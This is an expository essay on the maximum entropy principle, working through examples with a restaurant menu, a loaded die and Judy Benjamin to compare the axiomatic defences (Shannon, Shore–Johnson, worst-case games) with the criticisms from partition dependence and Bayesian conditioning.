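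Alon Drory disputes that the symmetries are enough to determine the answer. According to R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015), Drory derives all three classical answers, and others, from the same symmetries under rotation, scaling and shifting. This could happen if, for example, the random objects are points instead of lines, with each point the midpoint of a chord. Indifference to the circle's position then spreads the points evenly, and the answer is 1/4. The symmetries give a unique answer only once we specify what they act on, and Bertrand didn't. For straws thrown on a floor, the physical process determines this, and Jaynes's answer is convincing.

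### Splitting one outcome into two

Discrete states have the same difficulty, because the analyst has to decide what counts as one state. In the restaurant problem with an average price of $1.75, suppose the analyst lists grilled chicken and fried chicken separately, both at $2. The constraint is the same, but the calculation now has four states, and the multiplier changes.

| | Three states | Four states |
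|---|---|---|
| Burger | 0.466 | 0.391 |
| Chicken, both kinds together | 0.318 | 0.469 |
| Fish | 0.216 | 0.141 |

Chicken has overtaken burgers, although the analyst has learned nothing about what customers ordered. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld established this kind of dependence as a general result in 1986. The maximum-entropy distribution can change with the set of possibilities we choose to distinguish, even when the constraints hold equally well in each version. He concluded that maximum entropy inherits the familiar problems of the principle of indifference. (His objections about Bayesian models are a separate matter.)

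A reference measure fixes this case too. If each kind of chicken gets a starting weight of one half, minimizing relative entropy returns the original shares. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, prove more generally that if two people's starting distributions agree on every event that both can describe, their results will agree after any constraint. The dependence therefore comes entirely from the uniform starting weights. It disappears when every state splits into the same number of parts, so the shares would stay the same if all three meals came in two kinds at the same price. John Shore and Rodney Johnson derived maximum entropy from axioms that include part of this invariance.

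### Whether a new partition is new information

Defenders of the principle can reply that someone who distinguishes four dishes is in a different state of knowledge from someone who distinguishes three, so we should expect their answers to differ. Halpern and Koller give this reply some support by showing how little a method could do if its answers didn't depend on the description. Suppose a method, given no information, assigns probability α, strictly between 0 and 1, to an object being colorful. The same reasoning must give α for red if we describe the object only as red or not red, and likewise for blue and for green. But if "colorful" means having exactly one of these three colors, its probability is 3α, which isn't α. Halpern and Koller prove that, when the information consists only of plain facts, a method that is completely independent of the description can support almost no conclusions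 beyond what follows by logic. Such a method also can't treat unrelated matters as independent by default. Anyone who wants definite probabilities from little information therefore has to accept some dependence on how they describe the world, whether or not they use entropy.

Halpern and Koller don't think that counting the description as information excuses every dependence on it. Imagine two agents, one with sensors for temperature and motion and the other with sensors for color and distance. Each describes the world in terms of its own sensors, and neither has observed anything yet. If the description counts as information, they may reach different conclusions about the distance to a tree, and would have to swap conclusions if they swapped sensors. Halpern and Koller find this unreasonable. They recommend deciding which redescriptions are legitimate, such as replacing "colorful" with a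 list of colors, and choosing a starting distribution, or perhaps a set of them, that respects those redescriptions.

The defence works when the finer partition comes with a relevant fact. A die with four faces marked 1 has four ways of showing a 1, and quantum mechanics determines which arrangements of particles are different. The restaurant analyst might learn that customers choose from a menu with four separate entries, which is some reason to expect more chicken orders. But if two analysts have read the same menu, and one writes "chicken" where the other writes "grilled" and "fried", they have the same information and get different answers. This violates Jaynes's own requirement, and treating the partition as information doesn't help, because the analysts differ only in notation.

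Symmetry can't settle their disagreement. Grilled and fried chicken should have equal weights because swapping them leaves the problem unchanged. But swapping grilled chicken with the burger changes the problem, because the burger has no second version, so symmetry doesn't determine how much weight chicken as a whole should get. Jaynes claimed full objectivity for continuous quantities only when the statement of the problem suggests a definite transformation group, and he thought people could usually meet this condition by stating the problem more completely. For the menu, that would mean finding out how customers choose their meals.

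## Consistency requirements that single out entropy

After we agree on the states and their starting weights, we still need a reason to maximize −Σ p ln p instead of some other function of the probabilities. The counting argument gives one for many repetitions. For single cases, the usual defence is that any other function would violate a requirement that every reasonable method should meet.

### Shannon's theorem

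Claude Shannon's theorem of 1948 rests on three requirements for a measure of uncertainty:

- A small change in the probabilities changes the uncertainty only slightly.
- When all the alternatives are equally probable, the uncertainty grows with their number.
- If we learn the outcome in two stages, the uncertainty at the start equals the uncertainty about the first stage plus the average uncertainty that remains after it.

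The third requirement, the grouping rule, does most of the work. Take a fair die with three red faces, two blue and one green, and suppose we hear the color first and then the face. Let A(n) be the uncertainty of n equally probable alternatives. Red comes up half the time and leaves three faces to choose from, blue comes up a third of the time and leaves two, and green leaves nothing to learn. So

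A(6) = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + (1/2)A(3) + (1/3)A(2).

The same rule determines A. We can choose one of six things by first choosing one of two rows and then one of three columns, so A(6) = A(2) + A(3), and in general A(mn) = A(m) + A(n). The only increasing functions with this property are positive multiples of ln n. In natural units, the uncertainty about the color is therefore ln 6 − (1/2) ln 3 − (1/3) ln 2 = 1.011, which agrees with Shannon's formula. The same argument works for any rational probabilities, because we can always imagine enough equal faces, and the first requirement extends the result to all other probabilities.

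Requiring only that the uncertainties of independent events add would not single out Shannon's entropy, because the Rényi entropies, defined as ln(Σ p^q)/(1 − q) for a positive number q other than 1, also have this property. With q = 2, the uncertainty about the color is 0.944, and the average uncertainty that remains is 0.780 as before. The total is 1.725, which is less than the uncertainty about the face, ln 6 = 1.792, so the grouping rule fails. Korbel shows that Rényi entropies satisfy a modified rule that averages the remaining uncertainty in a different way. Shannon's theorem therefore depends on using the ordinary average, which is a natural choice but not the only possible one.

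Having a unique measure of uncertainty isn't by itself a reason to maximize it. In the restaurant with an average price of $1.75, an analyst might take the midpoint of the possible shares of fish, which gives 0.4375 for burgers, 0.375 for chicken and 0.1875 for fish. This distribution has an entropy of 1.043, slightly below the maximum of 1.051. The analyst can accept Shannon's theorem, agree that 1.043 correctly measures the uncertainty, and still see no reason to prefer the distribution with maximum entropy.

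### The Shore–Johnson axioms

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson instead put requirements on the method of choosing a distribution. The method maximizes some function of the probabilities subject to known expected values, and they required that solving the same problem in two ways give the same answer. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) stress in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data* that Shore and Johnson didn't require the function to measure uncertainty or anything else.

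Their first axiom, uniqueness, requires the method to give a single answer. This excludes, for example, maximizing the number of states with positive probability, a crude measure of uncertainty. For the loaded die, infinitely many distributions give all six faces a positive probability, so they tie for the maximum.

The second axiom is invariance. Renaming the states should change only the labels on the probabilities, so the function can't treat sixes differently from ones. For continuous quantities, the answer must not depend on which variable we use. This excludes the plain integral −∫ p ln p dx, which gave different answers for the side and the area of the square tiles, but it permits relative entropy.

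The third requirement, subset independence, concerns information about only some of the states. Suppose we learn that a die shows 3 or less 40 percent of the time, and that these low rolls average 2.5. Nothing we have learned distinguishes the high faces from one another, so each should have probability 0.2. The low faces should have the same relative probabilities as the faces of a three-sided die with a mean of 2.5, which are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. Maximizing the entropy of all six faces together gives this result, with probabilities of 0.046, 0.107 and 0.246 for the low faces.

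Shore and Johnson used this axiom to show that the function must be a sum with one term for each state, f(p₁) + … + f(pₙ), or give the same answers as such a sum. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list several published entropies that violate the axiom. These entropies combine two different sums, so a change in one group of states can affect the relative probabilities in another.

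The last axiom, system independence, concerns two systems with separate constraints. It should make no difference whether we treat them separately or as one large system. This is the axiom that leads to the logarithm, and the one that critics dispute. (Later presentations often add that the distribution should be uniform when there is no information. *Comment on “Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data”* (2019) notes that this was not among the original axioms.)

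### Two systems with separate constraints

Suppose we know that a die has a mean of 4.5 and that a restaurant's customers pay $1.75 on average. A joint state consists of a face and a meal. If λ and μ are the multipliers for the two constraints, maximizing Shannon's entropy over the 18 joint states gives probabilities proportional to

exp(−λ × face − μ × price) = exp(−λ × face) × exp(−μ × price).

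The joint distribution is the product of the two separate ones, so knowing what a customer ordered doesn't change the probabilities for the die. For example, the probability of a six and an order of fish is 0.347 × 0.216 = 0.075.

Pressé and colleagues show that, among sums with one term for each state, no essentially different function always does this. Let the two systems have separate probabilities uᵢ and vⱼ, and require the joint probability to be uᵢvⱼ. At the maximum, the slope of f must equal a constant plus a multiple of each constrained quantity:

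f′(uᵢvⱼ) = α + λaᵢ + μbⱼ.

On the right, one term depends on the first system's state and another on the second's. So f′ must turn a product into a sum, and the only smooth functions that do this are multiples of the logarithm plus a constant. If f′(p) is −ln p plus a constant, then f(p) is −p ln p plus a multiple of p. The extra part has the same total for every distribution, so it can't affect the answer, and the remaining part gives Shannon's entropy.

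We can see what other functions do in a case with only one unknown. A third of the adults in a town own a dog and a quarter wear glasses, but nobody has counted how many do both. The share who do both could be anything from 0 to 1/4.

| Method | Share who do both | Dog owners among glasses wearers | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize −Σ p ln p | 0.083 | 33% | 1.199 |
| Maximize Σ √p | 0.097 | 39% | 1.197 |
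| Minimize Σ p² | 0.042 | 17% | 1.176 |

With Shannon's entropy, dog ownership is as common among glasses wearers as among everyone else. The second method makes dog owners more likely to wear glasses and the third makes them less likely, although we have no information about any connection. Minimizing Σ p² is equivalent to maximizing the Rényi entropy with q = 2. This entropy is additive for independent systems, but maximizing it doesn't make dog ownership and wearing glasses independent.

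*The Principle of Minimum Justified Correlation Part I* (Van Drie, 2026), a draft for discussion, restates Jaynes's principle as a rule to select the distribution with the least correlation that the constraints justify. The entropy of a joint distribution equals the sum of the two separate entropies minus the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. When the constraints fix the separate distributions, maximizing the joint entropy is therefore the same as minimizing the mutual information. In the town, the constraints do fix them, and their entropies add up to 1.199. The mutual information is zero for the first method and 0.023 for the third. If a survey finds that a fifth of adults do both, the correlation is part of the information and the method keeps it. The equivalence is not exact when the separate distributions aren't fixed,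 and Van Drie offers the rule as an interpretation in those cases.

### Weak and strong independence

Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, objects that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on "unreasonably strong assumptions". Jizba and Korbel locate the problem in the last axiom, which has two possible readings:

- **Weak system independence:** if we calculate the joint distribution and then look at each system on its own, we get the same distribution as we would by treating that system separately.
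- **Strong system independence:** the joint distribution is also the product of the two separate ones.

The axiom as stated requires only the weak condition, but Shore and Johnson's proof uses the strong one. In the town, the constraints require that a third of adults own a dog and a quarter wear glasses, so all three methods agree on these proportions and satisfy the weak condition, but only Shannon's entropy satisfies the strong one.

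Jizba and Korbel report that the weak condition, with the other axioms, permits a whole family of functions:

U = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q)), for any q greater than zero.

As q approaches 1, U becomes e raised to the power of Shannon's entropy. Any increasing function of U has its maximum at the same distribution as U, so entropies with different names give the same method if they are increasing functions of U for the same q. The family includes the Rényi entropies and the Tsallis entropies, whose use for fitting heavy-tailed data is a separate dispute. Ferro and colleagues call it the Uffink–Jizba–Korbel family.

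It is doubtful whether the whole family satisfies even the weak condition. Suppose two restaurants serve the three meals at the usual prices, each with an average price of $1.25, and q = 1/2, which means maximizing Σ √p. The share of chicken is 0.139 if we calculate it for one restaurant alone, but 0.134 in each restaurant if we treat the nine pairs of meals as the states of one system. The two results should be equal. (They are for q = 2 with average prices of $1.75.) The last step of Jizba and Korbel's proof seems to replace the joint probability with the product of the separate ones, which is the assumption they wanted to avoid.

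Their objection to Shore and Johnson doesn't depend on that proof. Not knowing whether there is a connection is different from knowing that there is none, and setting the joint distribution equal to the product seems to assume that there is none. Pressé and colleagues regard the product as the proper default, because any other answer introduces a correlation that the data don't support. The town example supports the view of Pressé and colleagues. Someone who considers every share from 0 to 1/4 equally plausible will expect 1/8 of adults to both wear glasses and own dogs. Half of all glasses wearers would then own dogs, compared with a third of all adults, and nothing in the information explains the difference. But this is an argument for adopting strong independence, and someone who makes it concedes that the weaker consistency requirement doesn't imply strong independence.

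Ferro and colleagues argue that strong independence is wrong for some systems. If joint distributions are always products, combining systems multiplies their effective numbers of states, so the effective number of states grows exponentially with system size. Korbel describes a model of magnetic coins that can stick together. Each coin shows heads or tails, but the coins can also be grouped in many ways, so the number of configurations grows faster than exponentially. Ferro and colleagues recommend the wider family for systems whose number of states doesn't grow exponentially.

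But the fact that coins can stick together is information about which states are possible. We can list those states, including groups of stuck coins, and maximize Shannon's entropy over the list. Mixing two heaps of such coins creates states that neither heap had, so the heaps are no longer separate systems and the axiom doesn't apply. Pressé and colleagues similarly conclude that structure of this kind should enter through the constraints or the starting weights, not through a different entropy.

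Jizba and Korbel also give an example from quantum mechanics. A pair of particles has four joint states, and a measured quantity takes the values 1, 0, 0 and −1 on them. The pair is entangled, meaning correlated in a way that no mixture of separate states can reproduce, if one of the four has a probability above 1/2. Suppose the average of the quantity is 0.45. Shannon's entropy gives the first state a probability of 0.526, which implies entanglement. With q = 2 the probability is 0.475 and there is no entanglement. Jizba and Korbel think a method should not infer entanglement when an unentangled pair could have the same average. That is reasonable, but the measured quantity belongs to the pair as a whole, so the example doesn't test either version of system independence.

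Agreement on the axioms wouldn't settle whether the method works. Imre Csiszár later proved related theorems for a wider class of problems. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* notes that these theorems characterize the methods that obey certain axioms, but don't show that those methods are accurate or reliable.

### The worst-case argument

Another defence of maximum entropy does give a guarantee about results. Flemming Topsøe presented it in 1979 as a game, and Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid generalized it in 2004. A forecaster announces a distribution p, and an opponent then chooses the true distribution from those that satisfy the constraints. When a state x occurs, the forecaster loses −ln p(x), the surprise of that state. The forecaster wants to minimize the largest possible expected loss.

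In the restaurant with an average price of $1.75, the opponent can choose only the share of fish. The expected loss is linear in this share, so the worst case is always at one end of its range, where either nobody orders fish or nobody orders chicken.

| Forecast for burger, chicken and fish | Loss if nobody orders fish | Loss if nobody orders chicken | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.466, 0.318, 0.216 (maximum entropy) | 1.051 | 1.051 | 1.051 |
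| 0.4375, 0.375, 0.1875 (midpoint) | 0.942 | 1.144 | 1.144 |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.562 | infinite | infinite |

As with the loaded die, the average surprise of the maximum-entropy forecast depends only on the fixed average, so its expected loss is 1.051 whichever distribution the opponent chooses. Every other forecast has a worse worst case, because the opponent can choose the maximum-entropy distribution as the true one, and by Gibbs's inequality any other forecast then loses more than 1.051 on average. Unlike Shannon's theorem, this result gives the analyst who took the midpoint a reason to change.

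The reason applies only if logarithmic loss is the right loss. Weather forecasters often use squared loss instead, which sums the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. The best worst-case forecast is then 0.458, 0.333 and 0.208, with an expected loss of 0.635, while the maximum-entropy forecast's expected loss can reach 0.656. The squared-loss forecast is the permitted distribution with the smallest Σ p², the q = 2 member of the disputed family. Grünwald and Dawid showed more generally that each loss function has its own entropy and that, under broad conditions, maximizing that entropy gives the best worst-case forecast for that loss.

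Some problems come with a logarithmic loss. In Shannon's theory, a code designed for the distribution p uses a message of length about −ln p(x) to report state x, so the maximum-entropy distribution gives the code with the shortest average message in the worst case. A gambler who bets all their money each round, divided among the states, also has a logarithmic loss, because their long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the share placed on the winning state. A more general argument for the logarithmic loss is that, with three or more states, it is the only smooth loss that rewards honest forecasts and depends only on the probability given to the state that occurred. Someone who also cares how the forecast divided the remaining probability has no reason to accept the second of these conditions.

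The game also helps explain the case of the two kinds of chicken. A forecaster who must say whether the chicken will be grilled or fried plays a game with four states, while one who only has to say "chicken" plays a game with three. Each should use the maximum-entropy distribution for their own game. Their forecasts differ because they face different losses, even if they know the same things about the customers.

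The forecaster must also want protection against the worst case. Customers don't choose their meals to maximize the forecaster's loss, and someone with good reason to think that few people order fish might accept a higher possible loss for a lower probable one. The guarantee also holds only if the constraint is true. If the analyst misremembered the average price and it was actually $2.00, the maximum-entropy forecast has an average loss of 1.147, compared with 1.099 for equal shares.

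## Where the constraints come from, and the conflict with Bayesian conditioning

The restaurant's $1.75 is an average over meals that customers have already bought, but the maximum-entropy calculation uses it as an expected value, which is a property of the analyst's own probabilities for a meal nobody has ordered yet. The die problem involves the same substitution. In the 1962 wording that van Enk quotes, Jaynes gives the average of a very large number of past throws, asks for the probabilities on the next one, and then interprets the data as imposing a mean of 4.5 on those probabilities.

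### The constraint rule

This step, which critics call the constraint rule, sets the expected value of some quantity under the distribution equal to its average in a sample. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (1996), Uffink points out that the information people have consists of data, and that entropy is not used to turn data into a constraint. Other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities, and he finds Jaynes's argument for the usual way unsatisfactory.

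The rule is least plausible for small samples. A commenter on the forum post *The zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* compares it with Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from a uniform prior over the unknown probability of success. After nine successes in ten trials, Laplace's rule gives another success a probability of 10/12, or 0.833, while the constraint rule gives 0.9. After a single successful trial, the constraint rule gives another success a probability of 1.

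Some defenders of maximum entropy agree. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, insists that sample averages are experimental data and expected values are not. Suppose we have good reason to use an exponential family for some quantity f, and we estimate its multiplier λ from n observations by Bayes' theorem, starting from a prior density p(λ). The most probable λ then gives an expected value of

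F = (sample average of f) − (1/n) × d ln p(λ)/dλ.

The last term shrinks as n grows, so the constraint rule is a good approximation for large samples but can be a poor one for small ones.

A sample also doesn't tell us which average to use. Someone who has a list of throws knows the average of their squares, their cubes and anything else. For a die, imposing five such averages would simply reproduce the observed frequencies. Caticha concludes that something other than the data must single out the quantity, and he distinguishes four situations:

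| | Expected value known | Expected value unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity known to be relevant | Impose the value | Keep the exponential form and estimate the multiplier |
| Relevance unknown | Impose the value, with no assurance of good predictions | Impose nothing |

Physicists' problems usually fall in the top right-hand cell. Nobody knows the exact expected energy of a gas, but physicists know that energy is the relevant quantity, so they use the Boltzmann distribution and find β with a thermometer.

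### A prior over the die's biases

A Bayesian can use the reported average without turning it into a constraint. Only some sequences of throws average 4.5, so that average is an event we can condition on. This requires a prior over the die's possible biases. The simplest is the uniform prior from the discussion of counting, which makes every set of counts equally probable.

Suppose two throws averaged 4.5. They showed either a 3 and a 6 or a 4 and a 5, and the two cases are equally probable. With this prior, the probability of a face on the next throw is its count plus one, divided by the number of throws plus six. Averaging over the two cases gives faces 1 and 2 a probability of 1/8 each and the other four faces 1.5/8 each. The expected value of the next throw is only 3.75. After N throws that averaged 4.5, it is (4.5N + 21)/(N + 6).

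| | Expected value of next throw | Probability of a six |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throws averaging 4.5 | 3.75 | 0.188 |
| 10 throws averaging 4.5 | 4.13 | 0.259 |
| Limit of many throws | 4.50 | 0.342 |
| Maximum entropy | 4.50 | 0.347 |

Jaynes specified a very large number of throws, so the first two rows don't count against his example. But they matter to anyone who applies the constraint rule to ten observations.

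In the limit, the Bayesian agrees with the constraint rule about the expected value but still gives different probabilities for the faces. The difference is more striking for a die that averages 3.5, where maximum entropy gives every face 1/6, as if we had learned nothing. According to van Enk, the Bayesian's probabilities are 0.141 for faces 1 and 6, 0.166 for 2 and 5, and 0.193 for 3 and 4. Learning that the average is exactly 3.5 rules out almost every bias, and the remaining ones favor the middle faces. A die with that average can show a six at most half the time but a three as much as 83 percent of the time.

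Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, show the same effect with a three-sided die marked 1, 2 and 3, whose throws average 2. Maximum entropy gives each side a probability of 1/3. An average of 2 requires equal numbers of 1s and 3s, but the share of 2s could be anything from zero to one. If all sets of counts with that average are equally probable, the probabilities approach 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Neapolitan and Jiang think the right answer depends on where the die came from. If a reputable supplier of gambling equipment sold it, we were already almost sure that it was fair, and 1/3 each is sensible. If it came from a novelty shop, betting on 2 makes more sense.

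### Van Enk's two solutions

Van Enk compares this Bayesian solution with another of his own, in which he applies maximum entropy to beliefs about the die's biases instead of the next throw. He gives each set of face probabilities c₁, …, c₆ a density proportional to exp(−λ(c₁ + 2c₂ + … + 6c₆)) and chooses λ to make the expected mean 4.5.

| Face | Jaynes | Maximum entropy over biases | Conditioning on many throws |
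|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.068 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.083 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.145 | 0.153 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.218 | 0.262 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.380 | 0.342 |

Maximum entropy over biases fixes the die's mean only on average, while conditioning on many throws fixes it exactly. The same difference exists in physics between a system that follows the Boltzmann distribution and one with a fixed total energy, and it disappears for large systems. Van Enk shows that his two solutions likewise agree in the limit as the number of sides grows. But they don't approach Jaynes's solution. With a uniform prior over biases, the probability of face n tends to 1/(a + bn) instead of an exponential. The six-sided die already comes close to this form, since the reciprocals of the probabilities in the middle column (14.7, 12.0, 9.4, 6.9, 4.6 and 2.6) fall in nearly equal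 steps.

Both of van Enk's solutions come with error bars. When we condition on many throws, the standard deviations of the face probabilities range from 0.05 to 0.20, so he thinks it futile to argue over whether a six has probability 0.347 or 0.342. Someone who bets on a single throw can ignore the error bars, but someone who bets on two sixes in a row can't. Their probability is the average of c₆², which is 0.138, whereas squaring 0.342 gives only 0.117. (Van Enk's table has the standard deviations for 5 and 6 the wrong way round. The correct value for a six is 0.145.)

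Jaynes accepted that his distribution couldn't answer the question about two throws. He replied that it applied to a single toss and not to frequencies. This narrows his claim, but it makes the constraint rule harder to understand, because an average over many throws is itself a fact about frequencies.

With a different prior, Bayesian conditioning can give nearly the same answer as maximum entropy. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) treats maximum entropy as Bayesian inference with a prior that favors high-entropy distributions. For the die, we could weight each set of face probabilities by exp(αH), where H is its entropy. Setting α = 0 gives the uniform prior, and as α grows, the result of conditioning on a mean of 4.5 approaches Jaynes's answer. But choosing a large α means being almost certain from the start that the die is fair.

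### What Friedman and Shimony proved

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony showed that something like this certainty is unavoidable if maximum entropy is to agree with conditioning. The three-sided die shows why. With no information, each side has probability 1/3. If we learn that the expected value is 2.5, the maximum-entropy probabilities are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, and if we learn that it is 1.5, they are the same numbers in reverse order. Either way, the probability of a 2 falls from 1/3 to 0.268. It falls for every expected value except 2, which leaves it unchanged.

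A Bayesian can't accept this pattern. Friedman (1973) argues in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* that if new information might lower a probability but can never raise it, the probability was too high to begin with. A Bayesian can avoid this problem only by being certain beforehand that the probability won't be revised.

Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, sets out the argument for a six-sided die:

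1. With no information, each face has probability 1/6.
2. After we learn the expected value, maximum entropy gives face n the probability exp(−λn)/Z, with a different λ for each expected value.
3. If this change is conditioning, the probabilities in step 1 must be an average of those in step 2, weighted by how probable we thought each expected value was.
4. As a function of n, exp(−λn) curves upward unless λ is zero, and so does any weighted average of such curves. A curve that bends upward everywhere can't have the same height at three points, let alone six.
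5. All the weight must therefore be on λ = 0, which means being certain that the expected value will turn out to be 3.5.

For example, suppose we think we are equally likely to learn that the expected value is 4.5 or 2.5. Averaging the two maximum-entropy distributions gives 0.20, 0.16, 0.14, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.20. This average assigns too much probability to the outer faces and too little to the middle ones, and no other weights can fix this.

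The original proof needed a state whose value was exactly the mean, which an ordinary die doesn't have. Shimony's *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973) removes this condition with the argument from curvature. In statistical mechanics, the result implies that someone who knows only a system's energy levels must be certain that its surroundings have an infinite temperature, because only then are all the levels equally probable.

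### Is the certainty harmless?

Tribus and Motroni (1972), the first defenders of Jaynes, took the result as a demonstration of consistency rather than a problem. In *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, they argued that "the expected value is the plain average of the possible values" and "I have no reason to choose one value over another" mean the same thing, because both lead to the uniform distribution. Friedman replied that they mean the same thing only to someone who has already accepted Jaynes's rule, since the first describes a measurement and the second says that none has been made.

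Arthur Hobson argued in 1972 that the certainty was reasonable. If we apply maximum entropy to long sequences of throws instead of single throws, every sequence is equally probable, so the probability that the average is close to 3.5 approaches one as the sequences get longer. Hobson regarded this as only the best prediction available from the data, and he accepted that the prediction could still be wrong.

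Shimony answered that if a die's center of mass is slightly off-center, one face comes up more often and the long-run average usually shifts. To be certain that the average is 3.5, we would have to give zero probability to nearly every position the center of mass could have, and nobody who claims to be ignorant about the die can do that. This seems decisive against Hobson, because a person who knows only that a die has six faces doesn't know that it is well balanced.

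The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Brewer (2026), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, considers 100 unknown quantities, each with a uniform distribution between 0 and 100. This seemingly uninformative distribution implies that their average has an expected value of 50 and a standard deviation of only 2.89. He treats this narrow range as an unintended consequence of the uniform distribution. Statisticians often avoid it with a hierarchical model, which uses the exponential form but gives its multiplier a prior. The result is a mixture of maximum-entropy distributions, like our die that has a mean of either 4.5 or 2.5.

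Brewer proves that a hierarchical model still maximizes entropy relative to the original weights, even though a mixture of exponentials isn't itself an exponential. The constraint now fixes the entire distribution of the average, not just its expected value. Someone who uses such a model is therefore assuming much more than one number, even if they chose the prior for the multiplier only to express doubt about that number.

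This suggests a way to avoid Friedman and Shimony's result. In Caticha's classification, knowing that a quantity is relevant counts as information, even if its value is unknown. Someone who knows that the die's mean matters should start with a mixture, and learning the mean is then ordinary conditioning. But the starting probabilities for a single throw are no longer 1/6, and they depend on which quantity the person thinks is relevant. Someone who expected to learn the average square of the throws would start with different probabilities for the same die.

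### Private Benjamin's problem

In 1981 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen found another conflict, which doesn't involve averages. In his version of a scene from the film *Private Benjamin*, Judy Benjamin is lost in a region that is half Blue and half Red. Each half is divided equally between the headquarters company and the second company, and she gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. An officer then tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in Red, but that if she is, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area.

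To apply the principle, we find the distribution that satisfies this condition and has the smallest relative entropy with respect to her original one. If r is the new probability of Red, the relative entropy is

r ln(r/0.5) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/0.5) + rK,

where K = 0.75 ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.131.

The first two terms are smallest when r is 0.5. The last term comes from dividing Red unevenly, and it is proportional to r, the probability of being in Red, so lowering r reduces it. The minimum is at r = 1/(1 + e^K) = 0.467. The probability of Blue therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.533, although the officer told Judy nothing about whether she was in Blue or Red.

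Many people think the probability of Blue should have stayed at 0.5. If the officer had instead given odds of 3 to 1 for the second company's area, it would also have risen to 0.533. Any odds except even ones raise it, and Judy could work this out before she turned on the radio. Teddy Seidenfeld later proved that when we minimize relative entropy after learning the probability of B given A, the probability of A always falls unless the information changes nothing.

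The strongest point in favor of 0.533 is what happens with longer odds:

| Odds for the headquarters area, if in Red | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| even | 0.500 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.533 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.654 |
| certain | 0.667 |

If the officer rules out the second company's part of Red, three equally probable areas remain, and ordinary conditioning gives Blue 2/3. Someone who keeps the probability of Blue at 0.5 for odds of 99 to 1, or a million to 1, has to explain why that probability should jump to 2/3 at certainty.

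According to Yu, Anubav Vasudevan justified the maximum-entropy answer in 2020 by conditioning in a larger space. We can see how this might work by imagining many patrols dropped at random in the region. If four land in Red, the chance that exactly three are in the headquarters area is 25 percent. If eight land in Red, the chance of a 6–2 split is 11 percent, and if forty do, the chance of a 30–10 split is below 0.1 percent. A 3-to-1 split is therefore evidence that few patrols landed in Red. But the officer's odds may instead come from something unrelated to where Judy is, such as a map of Red deployments. Conditioning on the odds then leaves Blue at 0.5, the intuitive answer, which Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern defended in 1997 by conditioning on a space of possible distributions. Minimizing relative entropy gives 0.533 in both cases, because the constraint is the same regardless of how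 the officer learned the odds.

### Jaynes's reply

Friedman and Shimony's third step gives a probability to each expected value we might learn. They saw that a defender of Jaynes could refuse to do this. An expected value is a property of a distribution over the faces, so "the expected value is 4.5" isn't an event like "the throw is even". Jaynes agreed that such a proposition has no well-defined probability, and said that his critics needed to define their propositions and sample space as precisely as any other application of probability requires (quoted in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, Gaifman and Vasudevan, 2012).

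If we accept this, the proof fails at its third step. But the reply doesn't work when the number comes from a sample. The average of 1,000 throws is an event in the space of 1,000 throws, so anyone who has probabilities for those throws also has a probability for that average. Jaynes can say either that the 4.5 is a constraint and not an event, or that it is the average of past throws, but to say both he needs the constraint rule to connect them.

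Gaifman and Vasudevan also give an objection that doesn't require probabilities for constraints. They call a rule for changing probabilities "deceptive" if there is some event whose probability falls whenever the rule changes any probabilities. For Judy this event is being in Red. For a die it can be rolling a 3 or a 4, whose probability falls from 0.333 to 0.279 when the mean is 4.5. Anyone who uses a deceptive rule, notices this, and admits that relevant information might arrive can see that the event's present probability is too high. Gaifman and Vasudevan show that the problem always arises when we start with a positive probability for every state and learn a conditional probability. If we start from a uniform distribution and learn an expected value, it arises only for some quantities.

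They think Jaynes himself can avoid the objection because he used maximum entropy to choose a first distribution, not to revise an old one. If there were no earlier probabilities, no probability can have fallen. The quantity in the constraint must then have some special significance in what the person already knows, as energy does for a physicist. This defense doesn't help Judy, who had probabilities before the officer called.

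### Skyrms's larger space

The philosopher Brian Skyrms replied in 1985 that maximum entropy is conditioning in a space large enough to make the constraint an event. This space contains all long sequences of throws, treated as equally probable, and the conditional limit theorem shows that the two methods agree. In Yu's example, keeping only the sequences whose average is close to 5 gives a six its maximum-entropy probability, 0.478.

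Seidenfeld objected that the agreement requires a degenerate model. Most Bayesians would use an exchangeable model for repeated throws, in which the order of the results doesn't matter but earlier results can change the probabilities of later ones. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, this amounts to a prior over the die's biases. Treating all sequences as equally probable is the degenerate case, which puts the whole prior on a fair die.

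Yu defends Skyrms on two grounds. In an infinite space, an event can have probability one without being the only possibility, so a person who expects an average of 3.5 can still consider the sequences that average 5. Also, any larger space has a distribution over the averages we might observe, and we restrict that distribution when we start with equal probabilities for the faces and adopt any rule for revising them. Yu concludes that Friedman and Shimony's result is either harmless or a problem for every way of enlarging the space.

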